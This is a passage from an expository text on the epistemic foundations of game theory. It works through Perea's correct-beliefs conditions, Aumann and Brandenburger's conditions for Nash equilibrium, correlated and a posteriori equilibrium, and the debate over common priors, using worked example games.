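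So the correct beliefs assumption rules out blue, your favourite colour, although choosing it is easy to defend. You expect your friend to wear green because you think she expects you to wear green, and you think she expects that because she thinks you expect her to wear blue. Since you actually expect her to wear green, you think she is wrong about you at the third level, as in the hierarchy behind a.

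In another of Perea's examples, a teacher announces on Friday that there will be a surprise exam next week, and you decide whether to start studying on Saturday, Sunday, Monday, Tuesday or Wednesday. You need two days of study to pass. Passing adds 5 to your utility, each day of study subtracts 1, and six days of study earns a compliment from your father, which adds 4. The teacher gains if you study longer or if you fail. All five starting days are rationalizable. Starting on Sunday makes sense, for instance, if you expect the exam on Tuesday. The teacher would choose Tuesday if he expected you to start on Monday, and he would expect that if he thought you expected the exam on Wednesday. In every equilibrium, you are certain that the exam is on Friday, so the only Nash choices are Saturday, which earns the compliment, and Wednesday, which is just enough to pass.

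### A third player

With three players, you can believe that the others are right about your beliefs, and that they believe the same about their own, without having a simple hierarchy. In an example from Perea's lectures, you, Barbara and Chris each decide whether to go to a party. Staying at home is worth 2, a party you enjoy is worth 3, and one you don't enjoy is worth 0. You will enjoy the party only if both of the others go. Barbara and Chris have quarrelled, so each of them will enjoy it only if you go and the other one doesn't. The types below support your choice to go.

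| A player of type | is certain that | and that |
|---|---|---|
| You | Barbara 1 goes | Chris 1 goes |
| Barbara 1 | you go | Chris 2 stays |
| Chris 1 | you go | Barbara 2 stays |
| Barbara 2 | you go | Chris 1 goes |
| Chris 2 | you go | Barbara 1 goes |

Each type expects only rational choices. Barbara 1, for example, expects to find you there without Chris, so going is worth 3 to her, while Chris 2 expects her to be there and stays at home. You are certain that the others are of types Barbara 1 and Chris 1, and both are certain of your type, so you believe they are right about your beliefs. You also believe that each of them believes the others are right about his or her beliefs. But you expect Chris to go, and you think Barbara expects him to stay at home.

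A simple hierarchy doesn't allow this, because it contains only one belief about Chris. Let σ₁, σ₂ and σ₃ be the beliefs about you, Barbara and Chris. Suppose σ₁ assigns positive probability to your going. Then going must be optimal for you, so the probability that both of the others go is at least 2/3, and each of them goes with probability at least 2/3. Barbara therefore expects Chris to stay with probability at most 1/3. Going is worth at most 3 × 1/3 = 1 to her, so she stays, which contradicts her going with probability at least 2/3. So σ₁ must assign probability 1 to your staying. Without you, the party is worthless to Barbara and Chris, so they stay too, and staying at home is your only Nash choice.

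We therefore need a condition on beliefs about third players. A player has what Perea calls *projective beliefs* if he believes that each opponent shares his beliefs about the other opponents. For example, he believes that Barbara has the same beliefs about Chris as he does.

In a simple hierarchy, a player also treats his opponents' choices as independent. Perea ensures this with a condition from Brandenburger and Friedenberg, which requires a player to treat the choices as independent given the opponents' types. The condition still allows the correlation that the onlooker expects in Schelling's meeting problem, because that correlation comes from her uncertainty about what the two people believe. A player who is certain of his opponents' types can't expect any correlation between their choices.

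### Perea's seven conditions

Perea's 2007 theorem combines these requirements. A rational player makes a Nash choice if he

1. believes that his opponents are rational,
2. believes that they are right about his beliefs, and
3. treats their choices as independent given their types,

and if he also believes that each opponent

4. believes that her own opponents are rational,
5. believes that they are right about her beliefs,
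6. believes that they share her beliefs about third players, and
7. treats their choices as independent given their types.

Projective beliefs don't have to be assumed separately, because they follow from the other conditions. If you believe Barbara is right about your beliefs, you think she is right about what you expect Chris to do. If you also believe she thinks you share her view of Chris, you must think her view is the same as yours.

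The proof generalises the one for two players. The conditions on being right about beliefs make the player certain of one type for each opponent, and make each of those types certain of the player's own type. Projective beliefs make the opponents' types certain of one another, so everyone has the same belief about any given player. Under conditional independence, the belief about several opponents is the product of separate beliefs about each. The two levels of belief in rationality then give a Nash equilibrium, as before. Perea also proves the converse, that every Nash choice is rational for some player who meets all seven conditions. With two players, the conditions about third players and independence hold automatically, which leaves four.

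None of the seven can be dropped. For each one, Perea constructs a game and a small table of types in which a player meets the other six but can rationally make a choice that isn't a Nash choice. The games we have already solved can do the same work:

- **Belief that opponents are rational.** In the three-by-three game, let Row be certain of d and certain that Column is certain of a. He can rationally choose a, but he thinks she is choosing d when f would be better.
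- **Belief that opponents believe this of theirs.** Let Row be certain of d and certain that Column is certain of c, with each certain of the other's type. Column's choice of d is now rational, but Row thinks that she expects an irrational choice from him.
- **Belief that opponents are right about his beliefs, and belief that they believe this of theirs.** Matching pennies with the option to stay out covers both. Row fails one of these conditions and Column fails the other, and each can rationally choose heads.
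- **Belief that opponents have projective beliefs.** The types in the party example meet the other six conditions and allow you to go.
- **Independence, and belief that opponents satisfy it.** Brandenburger and Dekel's three-player game covers both. Let player 3 think the two matches equally likely and bet on a match, while players 1 and 2 expect that bet and each think the other's two choices equally likely. Player 3's belief is correlated. Player 1's own beliefs are independent, but he thinks that hers aren't, and he can rationally choose D. Only U, L and A survive when beliefs must be independent, so neither her bet nor his D is a Nash choice.

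Perea weakens the requirement that opponents be right about the player's whole belief hierarchy. The theorem still holds if the player believes only that they are right about his beliefs about their choices, and that they believe the same of their own opponents. In *Forward induction reasoning and correct beliefs*, Perea (2017) states the correct beliefs assumption in this weaker form and holds that all equilibrium concepts implicitly make this assumption.

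### Is the assumption reasonable?

In 2007 Perea thought the assumption could be reasonable. If you know little about your opponents and nothing suggests that they reason differently from you, the easiest way to guess their beliefs is to start from your own. Your own belief is then a focal point, much as Grand Central Station is for someone meeting a stranger in New York. By 2012 he was more critical. *Simple belief hierarchies* (Perea, 2012) called the additional conditions "rather artificial" and concluded that Nash equilibrium isn't a very plausible concept for studying how players reason.

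The focal-point argument explains why someone might hold a simple hierarchy, but it doesn't make other hierarchies unreasonable. If Row expects d in the three-by-three game, he can't project that belief onto Column and still think that everyone is rational. He could therefore stop expecting d, but he could equally well conclude that Column, who can't see what he expects, has guessed wrong. Dekel and Siniscalchi also treat correct beliefs as an addition to strategic reasoning. The textbook description of equilibrium is "rationality plus correct beliefs", and in their view strategic reasoning alone can't produce equilibrium behaviour.

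Hu and Kaneko argue instead that Nash's theory has the firmer foundation. They compare two decision rules in two-player games without probabilities. Under the Nash rule, a player's choice must be best against *all* the choices he predicts the other might make, and he makes those predictions by applying the same rule to the other player. Under rationalizability, his choice need only be best against *some* predicted choice. Hu and Kaneko object that this lets a player pick a prediction arbitrarily and assume that the other does the same. In their view, a player who follows the Nash rule respects the other as an independent decision-maker. In the three-by-three game, the Nash rule leads to b and e.

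Their objection has some merit, because common belief in rationality doesn't explain why Row expects d and not f. But it doesn't follow that Row picks his prediction arbitrarily. In the theory based on beliefs, he already has a belief when he chooses, and the word "some" is there because an analyst doesn't know which belief it is. The Nash rule also leaves predictions unexplained when a game has several equilibria and players who follow different ones don't reach an equilibrium. If two drivers can coordinate on left or on right, the rule gives neither of them a reason to expect one side over the other. Hu and Kaneko accept this and say that players in such games need something more, such as a social norm.

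## Must players really be right, or only think so?

Perea's seven conditions all concern a single player's beliefs. Row can meet them, and make a Nash choice, while being mistaken about everything Column thinks. The two drivers who expect different sides of the road both meet the conditions, and they still collide. To predict what players will do together, we need conditions that apply to all of them at once and ensure that they are right about each other.

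Battigalli and Bonanno (1999), in *Recent results on belief, knowledge and the epistemic foundations of game theory*, show that anyone who is consistent and aware of what she does and doesn't believe also believes that her beliefs are true. So each driver thinks that he himself is right. Perea's theorem was about whether a driver thinks the *other* is right, which is a separate question from whether either of them is in fact right.

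### What two players have to know

Aumann and Brandenburger (1995), in *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, start by observing that if each player is rational, knows his own payoffs and knows what the others will choose, the choices form a Nash equilibrium, because each is a best reply to the rest.

The players don't even have to think each other rational. In one of Aumann and Brandenburger's examples, Row and Column each choose "high" or "low". They get 2 each if both choose high, 1 each if both choose low, and nothing otherwise. Both choose low, and each is certain that the other will. But Row thinks there is an even chance that Column considers his two choices equally likely. If she does, she expects 1/2 from low and 1 from high, so choosing low is irrational. Row therefore gives probability 1/2 to Column being irrational, but the two are still in equilibrium.

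It is a strong assumption that each player knows what the other will choose, and in matching pennies two rational players can't both know this. Aumann and Brandenburger's main result for two players assumes instead that they know each other's beliefs. If both players know the payoffs, know that both are rational, and know what each believes about the other's choice, then the two beliefs form a Nash equilibrium.

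The proof is the same as for simple hierarchies, except that σ₂ is now Row's actual belief about Column's choice and σ₁ is Column's actual belief about Row's choice. Column knows σ₂, Row's payoffs and that Row is rational, so she expects him to make only choices that are optimal against σ₂. Likewise, Row expects Column to make only choices that are optimal against σ₁. Both steps take place in Row's mind in Perea's version, while here one of them depends on what Column actually believes.

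Under Aumann and Brandenburger's condition, the players must be right about each other's beliefs, even though "know" means only belief with probability 1. Both players are certain of the same pair of beliefs, σ₁ and σ₂. Each player knows his own belief, so Row can be certain that his is σ₂ only if it is. Column is also certain that Row's belief is σ₂, so she is right about him, and he is right about her for the same reason. The two drivers fail the condition because one is certain that both expect left and the other that both expect right.

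The players can still be wrong about choices. In the two-by-two game from the discussion of Nash choices, Row thinks left and right are equally likely, so top and bottom are each worth 1 to him. Column is certain that he will choose bottom. Both can know these beliefs, the payoffs and that the other is rational, and Row may still choose top. If Column has chosen left, she then gets 0, when right would have given her 1. Top and left are not an equilibrium, even though her belief was part of one.

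The conditions leave out common knowledge of rationality because it would add nothing. When Column doesn't know Row's belief, she has to work out which beliefs he could hold, and each further level of belief in rationality rules out more of them. If she knows his belief, she only needs to know that he is rational to know which choices to expect. Tan and Werlang had proved the two-player result in 1988 with common knowledge of the payoffs, the beliefs and the players' rationality. Many economists had also linked Nash equilibrium to common knowledge of some kind, and Aumann and Brandenburger include their own earlier work among the examples.

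### Three or more players

With a third player, Matt, there are two beliefs about Row's choice, Column's and Matt's, and they may differ. Matt may also think that Row's and Column's choices are correlated. Aumann and Brandenburger deal with both problems by adding two conditions:

- The players have a *common prior*: their beliefs differ only because they have different information, so that one probability distribution would yield all of them.
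- Their beliefs about one another's choices are common knowledge, so everyone knows them, knows that everyone knows them, and so on.

The payoffs and the players' rationality still need only be known to everyone. All the players then have the same belief about any given opponent and treat their opponents' choices as independent, and these shared beliefs form a Nash equilibrium.

Common knowledge of beliefs makes the three players' choices independent under the prior. If Matt's belief about Row and Column is common knowledge, it is the same whichever choice Matt makes, so Matt's choice carries no information about theirs. The same is true of Row's choice and Column's. One could instead assume, much as Perea does, that the players agree about third players and treat choices as independent. Mutual knowledge of beliefs is then enough. Aumann and Brandenburger prove this too but consider it of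 limited interest, since they find independence "dubious as an assumption".

One of their examples shows why a common prior is needed. Row and Column play matching pennies, and the winner gets 1. A third player, Matt, can either take a guaranteed 2 or bet that the coins match, which pays 3 if they do and nothing if they don't. His choice doesn't affect the other two. In the only equilibrium, heads and tails are equally likely for both coins, so the bet is worth 1.5 on average and Matt takes the 2.

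Now suppose Row and Column each think the other's coin is equally likely to show heads or tails. Matt agrees about each coin separately, but he thinks the coins will match with probability 3/4. The bet is then worth 2.25 to him, so he bets, and the others expect him to. All of this and everyone's rationality can be common knowledge, but these beliefs are not an equilibrium and can't come from a common prior. Whichever side Row picks, he thinks Column's coin is equally likely to show heads or tails, so any prior that yields Row's belief gives a match probability 1/2, not Matt's 3/4.

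The same game shows that common knowledge of beliefs is also needed. This time the players have a common prior, and Row and Column know which of three situations they are in. The first is three times as likely as the second, which is three times as likely as the third. Matt learns less. He may learn only that *either* the first situation holds and the coins match *or* the second holds and they don't, so he gives a match probability 3/4. In the second situation he may instead learn that *either* the second holds and the coins match *or* the third holds and they don't, which also leads him to 3/4. Row and Column therefore know what Matt believes in the second situation, and he knows what they believe, but he still bets. By adding more situations, Aumann and Brandenburger can make the players know each other's beliefs to any finite level without producing an equilibrium.

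In 1999 Ben Polak pointed out that if the payoffs are common knowledge too, the conditions for three or more players imply common knowledge of rationality after all. Every choice that anyone considers possible is optimal against the belief of the player who would make it. Whether it is optimal depends only on the payoffs and the beliefs, and both are common knowledge. So it is also common knowledge that everyone expects only rational choices. The argument doesn't apply to the two-player theorem, which doesn't require the beliefs to be common knowledge.

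Paulo Barelli weakened both added conditions in 2009. *Correlated-belief equilibrium* (Tsakas 2016) explains the change in terms of bets. A common prior exists exactly when there is no bet that all the players expect to gain from, even one that nobody could settle. For example, nobody could settle a bet in which Bob pays Ann if she thinks Carol is more likely than not to choose left, because only Ann knows what she thinks. Barelli rules out only bets that the players' choices would settle. Formally, he requires a distribution over situations in which, for each player, the probability of each combination of choices equals the average probability that player gives it. In place of common knowledge, he requires each player's belief about the others' choices to be the same in every situation with positive probability.

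Matt's beliefs still fail Barelli's test. Suppose Row and Matt agree that Row will pay Matt 2 if the coins match and Matt will pay Row 3 if they don't. Matt expects to gain 0.75 and Row expects to gain 0.5, and anyone who sees the coins can settle the bet. Tsakas weakens the condition further by ruling out only bets on a single player's choice. Matt's beliefs pass this test because nobody disagrees with him about either coin taken alone, but the condition now guarantees only that players are right about each opponent separately, not that their beliefs form a Nash equilibrium. In 2014, Bach and Tsakas instead imposed conditions like Barelli's on only certain pairs of players. The beliefs still form a Nash equilibrium, though players outside those pairs may doubt each other's rationality.

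Dekel and Siniscalchi argue that the betting interpretation, which was developed for uncertainty about outside events, needs modifying when the players are uncertain about one another's choices.

### Believing that others are rational and knowing it

Common belief in rationality allows a player to be wrong about whether his opponent is rational, but common knowledge of rationality doesn't. The game with rows T, M and B shows what difference this makes to play. Only B and R are rationalizable in it, and M is rational for no belief. Consider two possible states of the world:

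| | Row chooses | Row is certain of | Column chooses | Column is certain of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **State 1** | M | state 1 | R | state 2 |
| **State 2** | B | state 2 | R | state 2 |

Suppose state 1 is the actual state. Column is certain that Row will choose B, and R is her best reply to B. She also thinks that Row is rational, since in state 2 he expects R and B is his best reply to it. Row correctly believes that Column will choose R and that she is rational. He also knows that she thinks him rational. Nobody doubts an opponent's rationality at any higher level either, so common belief in rationality holds as Perea defines it. But Row has chosen M, which gives him 1, when B would have given him 3. Column gets 0, although L would have given her 4.

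The model has the same form as Battigalli and Bonanno's example in which the earth isn't flat but someone considers possible only a state in which it is. If Column *knew* things rather than just believed them, she could not rule out the actual state. In state 1, where Row is irrational, she would have to consider that state possible, so she wouldn't know that he is rational. Common knowledge of rationality therefore guarantees that the players are rational and that they make rationalizable choices.

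This gap exists only because Perea's definition doesn't cover what Row believes about himself. In Bonanno's models, common belief in rationality includes each player's belief that he himself is rational. A player knows his own choice and his own beliefs, so he can't be wrong about his own rationality. Row fails this version of the condition in state 1. Bonanno proves that when the condition holds, every player's actual choice is rationalizable. Dekel and Siniscalchi leave beliefs about oneself out of their models, so they add the players' rationality as a separate assumption.

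Knowledge can matter even when everyone is rational. Bonanno also considers a stricter standard, under which a choice is irrational if some other choice is never worse in the cases the player considers possible and is better in at least one of them. In his example, each player has a safe choice that is always worth 1. Row's risky choice is worth 1 if Column plays safe and 0 if she takes her risk. Column's risky choice is worth 1 if Row takes his risk and 0 if he plays safe. Suppose both take the risk, Column because she is certain that Row will, and Row because he is certain that she won't. Given these beliefs, each player expects 1 from either choice, so both meet the stricter standard, and it can be common belief that they do. But Row is mistaken and gets 0. If he had knowledge, he would have to consider Column's actual choice possible, and then his risky choice would fail the standard.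 So under this standard, common knowledge of rationality excludes an outcome that common belief in rationality allows.

### Can rationality and correctness conflict?

Aumann and Brandenburger assume that players know each other's particular beliefs. Mehmet Ismail asked what happens if each player knows only that the other is rational and has correct beliefs. In *Rationality and correctness in n-player games* (2022), he argued that these two pieces of knowledge can conflict. If Row knows that Column will be right about his choice and will reply to it rationally, he can predict her reply to each choice he might make. He should therefore make the choice that does best against her best reply to it. Column can reason the same way, and the choices they arrive at may not be best replies to each other.

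We can see both the force of the argument and its weakness in the following game.

| | left | right |
|---|---|---|
| **up** | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| **down** | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

Row reasons that if he chooses up, Column will foresee it and choose left, which gives him 2. If he chooses down, she will foresee that and choose right, which gives him 3. So he chooses down. Column reasons that Row's best reply is up whatever she does, so she chooses left. The outcome is down and left, but Row expects right and Column expects up. Both are wrong, although each is supposed to know that the other's belief will be correct.

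But down is strictly dominated, because Row would get 1 more from up whatever Column does. He chooses down only because he reasons as if choosing it would make her expect it. Column chooses without seeing his choice, so her belief is already fixed. In the standard theory, a rational choice is one that is best for a fixed belief about the other player's choice, and down isn't best for any such belief. If Column is right about Row, her belief matches the choice he makes, but it needn't have matched if he had chosen differently.

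The conflict disappears under the standard definition. Row can choose up, expect left and know that Column expects up, while Column chooses left and knows all this. Both players are then rational and have correct beliefs. Aumann and Brandenburger include the players' choices in their description of a state. They answer the worry that this takes away a player's freedom by saying that he may do something else, but "then the state is different". Their theory doesn't require Column's belief to be correct in that other state.

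Ismail's argument shows that knowing "she will be right about me, whatever I do" is much stronger than knowing "she is right about me". The first would suit an opponent who can read minds or has seen the choice before replying.

The December 2023 revision, by Bastianello and Ismail, centers on what they call the "mutual assumption of rationality and correctness". They prove that it holds in every two-person zero-sum game but not in games in general. The reasoning above would lead us to expect the zero-sum result, because Column's best reply in such a game is always the one that hurts Row most. If Row expects her to foresee his choice, he will pick the option, or the mixture, with the best worst case. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that when both players do this, neither can gain by changing. In zero-sum games it therefore makes no difference whether Row thinks Column's belief would follow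 his choice.

### Why would anyone be right?

Aumann and Brandenburger describe players who know each other's beliefs, but their theorems don't explain how the players learned them. The one story they offer is about a woman buying a car. The salesman has statistics on how customers bargain, and she knows them too, so she knows what he expects of her. They admit that the story "has its pros and cons". It is plausible because the buyer has learned a fact about the salesman, which she could not have worked out by thinking about the game.

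Experience is a more general source of correct beliefs, and Dekel and Siniscalchi suggest that learning may justify Nash equilibrium better than any theorem about beliefs. Players who have watched what others do can form correct beliefs about their choices. Aumann and Brandenburger's first observation is then enough for Nash equilibrium, and players don't need any view of the others' beliefs or rationality.

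How much players learn depends on what they see. Tsakas compares equilibrium concepts in which a player's belief only has to fit the evidence he receives over many rounds. If he sees every combination of choices, his belief has to be correct and the result is a Nash equilibrium. If he sees a separate record for each opponent, he can go on thinking that their choices are correlated. Matt would learn from separate records of Row's and Column's coins that each shows heads half the time, but he could still believe that they match three times in four. He would discover his mistake from a record of the pairs, or from his own winnings. Learning also takes repetition, and Bernheim objected that players who know they will meet again are playing a different game. The objection is weaker when the opponents change from round to round and only the general pattern of play stays the same.

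Brandl and Brandt (2026), in *Equilibrium Play Without Mutual Knowledge of Rationality*, try to reach equilibrium in two-player games without any knowledge of beliefs or rationality. They consider rules that mark some of each player's choices as plausible, both in a game and in every smaller game that results from removing choices. They put two conditions on such a rule:

- All of a player's plausible choices must be best replies to one and the same belief.
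- Plausible choices must stay plausible when implausible ones are removed.

If the first condition allowed a different belief for each choice, the largest set the two conditions permit would be the rationalizable choices. Requiring a single belief narrows this set to equilibrium. In the three-by-three game, no single belief makes both a and c rational, so they can't both be plausible. Any rule that meets both conditions leaves only b and e.

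We can see why by removing only Column's implausible choices. Row's plausible choices must stay plausible, so they are all best replies to a single belief about Column's plausible choices. Similarly, removing only Row's implausible choices shows that Column's plausible choices are all best replies to a single belief about Row's plausible choices. Each belief gives positive probability only to best replies to the other, so the two beliefs form a Nash equilibrium. In almost all zero-sum games the equilibrium is unique, and the plausible choices are exactly those with positive probability in it.

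The players must still share the understanding that judgements of plausibility still hold after implausible choices are removed. This is less than knowing each other's beliefs, but it isn't obvious why two strangers would share it. Some games that aren't zero-sum allow no rule that meets both conditions. In a coordination game, several rules meet them, and Brandl and Brandt say that convention determines which equilibrium the players settle on.

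A public recommendation can establish a convention. If an official announces that everyone will drive on the left, each driver has a reason to expect others to do so and to think that they expect the same of him. The recommendation can last only if it is an equilibrium. Suppose someone recommends a and d in the three-by-three game. If Column expects Row to comply, she will choose f, and if Row foresees that, he will choose c. If someone recommends b and e instead, neither player has a reason to deviate, provided each thinks the other will comply.

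Conversation helps in the same cases. A driver who says he will keep left wants the other driver to believe him and has no reason to lie. In matching pennies, if the player who wants the coins to differ says "heads" and his opponent believes him, she will show heads and he can win by showing tails. He has this reason to say "heads" whatever he plans to show, so a rational opponent ignores what he says.

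All of these sources lie outside the players' reasoning about the game. Two strangers who meet once, without a record of past play, a convention or a chance to talk, have only the payoffs to go on, and Perea's criticism is strongest in this situation. Row can reason that Column will avoid a dominated choice, but in the three-by-three game he can't infer from her rationality that she has guessed his belief, however far he takes the reasoning. Dekel and Siniscalchi similarly find the conditions behind equilibrium very strong and hard to regard as a justification for it. They think the theorems are useful for showing where the justification has to come from something else. They also treat common belief in rationality as a benchmark, as economists treat perfect competition, rather than as a realistic assumption.

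## What lies between correct beliefs and no restriction at all?

A player with a simple belief hierarchy has no doubt about what the others believe. Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, called mixed Nash equilibria "quite special and rather unnatural" because they exclude such doubt. He assumed instead that the players have a common prior, so their beliefs can differ only because they have learned different things. This assumption allows a player to be unsure what the others expect him to do, but it still rules out many of the hierarchies that common belief in rationality allows.

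### Different beliefs from one prior

Aumann's example is the game of chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other.

| | swerve | straight |
|---|---|---|
| **swerve** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **straight** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

Suppose the prior gives probability 1/3 to each cell except the crash. If Row swerves, he thinks Column is equally likely to swerve or go straight, so swerving is worth (6 + 2)/2 = 4 and going straight is worth 3.5. If Row goes straight, he is certain that Column will swerve, so going straight is worth 7 and swerving is worth 6. Both choices are rational, and the same holds for Column.

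On Aumann's account, Row's belief about Column depends on his own choice because both follow from some piece of information Row has, not because he learns anything from choosing.

These beliefs are not simple. If Row swerves, he thinks there is an even chance that Column swerves too. If Column swerves, she is unsure whether Row is also swerving or is going straight because he is certain that she will swerve. So Row gives probability 1/2 to Column being unsure what he believes.

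Perea calls hierarchies of this kind *symmetric*. We can give each pairing of a Row type and a Column type a weight, here 1/3, so that every type's probabilities are proportional to its weights. Both types in a pairing use the same weight, so the weights form a common prior. The hierarchy behind a in the three-by-three game has no such weights. Row's type r1 is certain of k1, so their pairing must have a positive weight, but k1 is certain of r2, so the same pairing must have a weight of zero.

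### Correlated equilibrium

A symmetric hierarchy and common belief in rationality together lead to *correlated equilibrium*. In its simplest form, a mediator draws a cell of the table from a distribution that everyone knows, and privately tells each player his own part of it. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no player can gain by disobeying while the others obey. For Row, this means that for every choice x and every alternative y,

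Σₖ p(x, k) · [u(x, k) − u(y, k)] ≥ 0,

where k runs over Column's choices, p is the distribution and u is Row's payoff.

A correlated equilibrium can arise without a mediator. Aumann proved that if the players share a prior and are rational in every situation the prior covers, their choices are distributed as in a correlated equilibrium. To see why, suppose Row chooses x on several pieces of information. Since x is a best reply to his belief each time, it is also a best reply to the average of those beliefs, as the inequality requires. Conversely, any correlated equilibrium arises in this way, because a mediator's message is one kind of information.

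In chicken, the prior above gives each driver an expected payoff of 5, while the mixed Nash equilibrium, in which each swerves with probability 2/3, gives each driver 14/3. *Characterizing Solution Concepts in Terms of Common Knowledge of Rationality* (2016) describes the difference in terms of the prior, which in a Nash equilibrium is a product of separate distributions, one for each player. A player's belief about the others is therefore the same whatever he chooses.

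A correlated equilibrium can also support choices that no Nash equilibrium does. In Brandenburger and Dekel's three-player game, player 3's bet on a match, B, is not a Nash choice. But suppose players 1 and 2 watch a coin toss that player 3 can't see, and choose U and L on heads and D and R on tails. Each of them gets 2 by following the coin and 0 by going against it. Player 3 thinks (U, L) and (D, R) are equally likely, so B is rational for her.

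In the three-by-three game, a common prior is as restrictive as correct beliefs. Write P(a, d) for the prior probability of a and d. Row chooses a only if he thinks d at least twice as likely as f, so P(a, d) ≥ 2P(a, f). The conditions for f, c and d are similar, and together they give

P(a, d) ≥ 2P(a, f) ≥ 4P(c, f) ≥ 8P(c, d) ≥ 16P(a, d).

All four probabilities must be zero, so a and c can occur only with e. Neither is rational against e. Row therefore always chooses b, and Column replies with e.

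This argument works only if the prior treats a player's choice as part of his information. Dekel and Siniscalchi show what can happen otherwise with an example that fits the three-by-three game. Let the prior give probability 1/4 to each of (a, e), (b, d), (b, f) and (c, e), and let one type of Row account for the first two cells. If his belief depends only on his type, he thinks d and e are equally likely, so a and b are worth 1.5 each and he may choose either. The other types are indifferent in the same way. Everyone expresses common belief in rationality, yet a and c both occur.

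An outside observer who knows the prior could make money from this Row by offering him a bet. The observer pays Row 1 if Row chooses a against d or b against e, and Row pays the observer 0.5 if he chooses a against e or b against d. Row expects to gain 0.25 whichever he chooses, but the observer knows that only the pairings in which Row pays occur. Dekel and Siniscalchi therefore add the condition that once we know a player's type, we must learn nothing more about the others from his choice.

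### One theory per choice

Aumann's original 1974 definition let players see any signals before choosing. In the *canonical* form, a mediator names only a choice. Aumann regarded the two as equivalent for practical purposes, because extra information that never changes a player's choice can be left out. In *Two definitions of correlated equilibrium*, Bach and Perea (2020) agree that the two forms produce the same distributions of choices, but show that they differ in which beliefs they allow and which choices are optimal once players have received their information.

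In another version of Matt's game, Row and Column each show a coin. Row wins 1 from Column if the coins match and loses 1 if they don't. Matt can take 1 from the bank or bet that Row's coin will show heads. If it does, Row pays him 1, and otherwise he gets nothing. So betting is as good as taking the 1 from the bank only if Matt is certain of heads.

In a correlated equilibrium, Matt always takes the 1 instead of betting, and Row's coin shows heads half the time. Matt would bet only when certain of heads, so Row would lose every bet. Row couldn't recover the money from Column, who can hold Row's average winnings to zero by tossing a fair coin. Row would therefore do better to toss a fair coin himself, since he would break even with Column and pay Matt only half as often.

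In the canonical form, Matt hears only "take the 1". He thinks heads has probability 1/2, so the bet is worth 0.5 to him and isn't rational. Under the original definition, Matt may also have seen Row's coin. He still takes the 1, so nothing changes for Row or Column and this is still a correlated equilibrium. But if he has seen heads, the bet is worth 1 to him, so it would be as rational as taking the 1. The bet survives in the same way top did as a Nash choice, although no equilibrium gives it positive probability.

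In this second case, Column thinks Matt may take the 1 either because he is certain of heads or because he is certain of tails. Bach and Perea's condition of *one theory per choice* forbids this, since no two different beliefs in a player's belief hierarchy may explain the same choice by the same person. Common belief in rationality and a common prior characterise Aumann's original correlated equilibrium, and the canonical form also requires one theory per choice.

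One can also keep the mediator and replace each of the player's choices with two clones, which gives the "doubled game". *Axioms for Correlated Equilibrium* (2026) describes a result in which the payoffs a player can rationally expect are the expected payoffs he could have after hearing a recommendation in some correlated equilibrium of his doubled game. For example, if Matt had a red button and a blue button that both take the 1, a mediator could tell him to press red when Row shows heads and blue when Row shows tails.

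### When the priors differ

Suppose now that each player has his own prior. We can then support the choices a, c, d and f with a mediator whose methods Row and Column disagree about:

- Row thinks the mediator recommends (a, d) half the time and (c, f) half the time.
- Column thinks he recommends (c, d) half the time and (a, f) half the time.

If the mediator tells Row to choose a, Row is certain that Column was told to choose d, and a is his best reply to d. If the mediator tells Column to choose d, she is certain that Row was told to choose c, and d is her best reply to c. The other two recommendations work in the same way, so both players always obey. Each expects a payoff of 3, although the two payoffs in each of these cells add up to only 3.

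This is a *subjective correlated equilibrium*, a concept that also goes back to Aumann's 1974 paper. When priors differ, the definition has a loophole. If a player must do well only on average under his own prior, he can plan any choice for signals to which he gives probability zero. Brandenburger and Dekel illustrate this with a dominated choice, and it can happen in the game with rows T, M and B. Suppose Row will learn which of two states holds, and he is certain in advance that it will be state 1. He plans to choose T in state 1 and M in state 2. Column thinks the states are equally likely, so L is worth 2 to her and R is worth 0.5. She chooses L, and T is Row's best reply to it, but neither T nor L is rationalizable. Column chooses L because she thinks Row might choose M, which is not rational under any belief. Planning to choose M in state 2 doesn't lower Row's expected payoff, because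 he gives that state probability zero.

An *a posteriori equilibrium* requires each player's choice to be optimal after every signal, including those he had thought impossible. Brandenburger and Dekel proved that the choices made in such equilibria are exactly the rationalizable ones.

1. Take all the choices that players make in an a posteriori equilibrium. Each is a best reply to some belief about the others' choices from the same collection. The collection is therefore a best reply set, so all the choices in it are rationalizable.
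2. Conversely, pick a belief about rationalizable choices for each rationalizable choice, so that the choice is a best reply to it. Let a mediator recommend rationalizable choices, and let each player respond to a recommendation with the belief picked for it. Every player then obeys. The beliefs need not fit into one prior, because each player may have his own.

For the version of rationalizability that requires independent beliefs, each player must also treat the others' signals as independent, whatever signal he receives himself.

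Dekel and Siniscalchi describe the theorem as replacing the players' mistakes about each other's choices with mistakes about the correlating device. In the hierarchy behind a, Row thinks Column is wrong about what he believes. In the mediator's version, everyone is right about how the others respond to each recommendation, but Row and Column disagree about which recommendations the mediator gives together. Both versions produce the same choices, so an analyst who sees only choices can't tell whether the players misjudge one another's beliefs or started from different priors.

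Errors in handling information can have the same effect. *Correlated Equilibrium with Generalized Information Structures* (Brandenburger, Dekel and Geanakoplos, 1992) studies players who share a prior but take what they learn at face value, without considering what they would have learned had things been otherwise. In its matching pennies example, one player sometimes overlooks the bad news that his opponent has picked the side that beats him, and both players expect to win on average. Any equilibrium with differing priors has an equivalent with a common prior and such errors, and vice versa.

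Brandenburger and Dekel also give a condition under which an a posteriori equilibrium leads to a Nash equilibrium. With two players, it is enough that neither player's private information ever changes his belief about what the other will do, even if their priors differ. The example with the mediator doesn't meet this condition because Row's belief moves from d to f when the recommendation changes from a to c.

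### Should rational players share a prior?

Aumann acknowledged that the common prior is the one part of his model that doesn't follow from the Bayesian theory of choice. In Leonard Savage's version of that theory, a rational person's probabilities must be consistent with each other but need not match anyone else's. This is the main objection to the assumption, and it is stronger in games, where the prior has to cover the players' own choices and beliefs. The prior describes what players would think before they had any information, and they may never have been in that position. Hédoin (2016), in *Bayesianism and the Common Prior Assumption in Game Theory*, finds Aumann's defence of the assumption purely formal and doubts that one can give the common prior a substantive meaning.

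Aumann's defence starts from the difference between probabilities and tastes. People can sensibly ask an expert what probabilities to assign, but not what tastes to have, and they criticise each other for wishful thinking. He concluded that probabilities should depend on information, and that two people who have always had exactly the same information have no rational basis for disagreeing. He also made the practical argument that differing priors allow too much. In one of his zero-sum games, each player has a single optimal choice, and these choices give Row 1 and Column −1. With differing priors, both players can avoid those choices and each expect to win 3.

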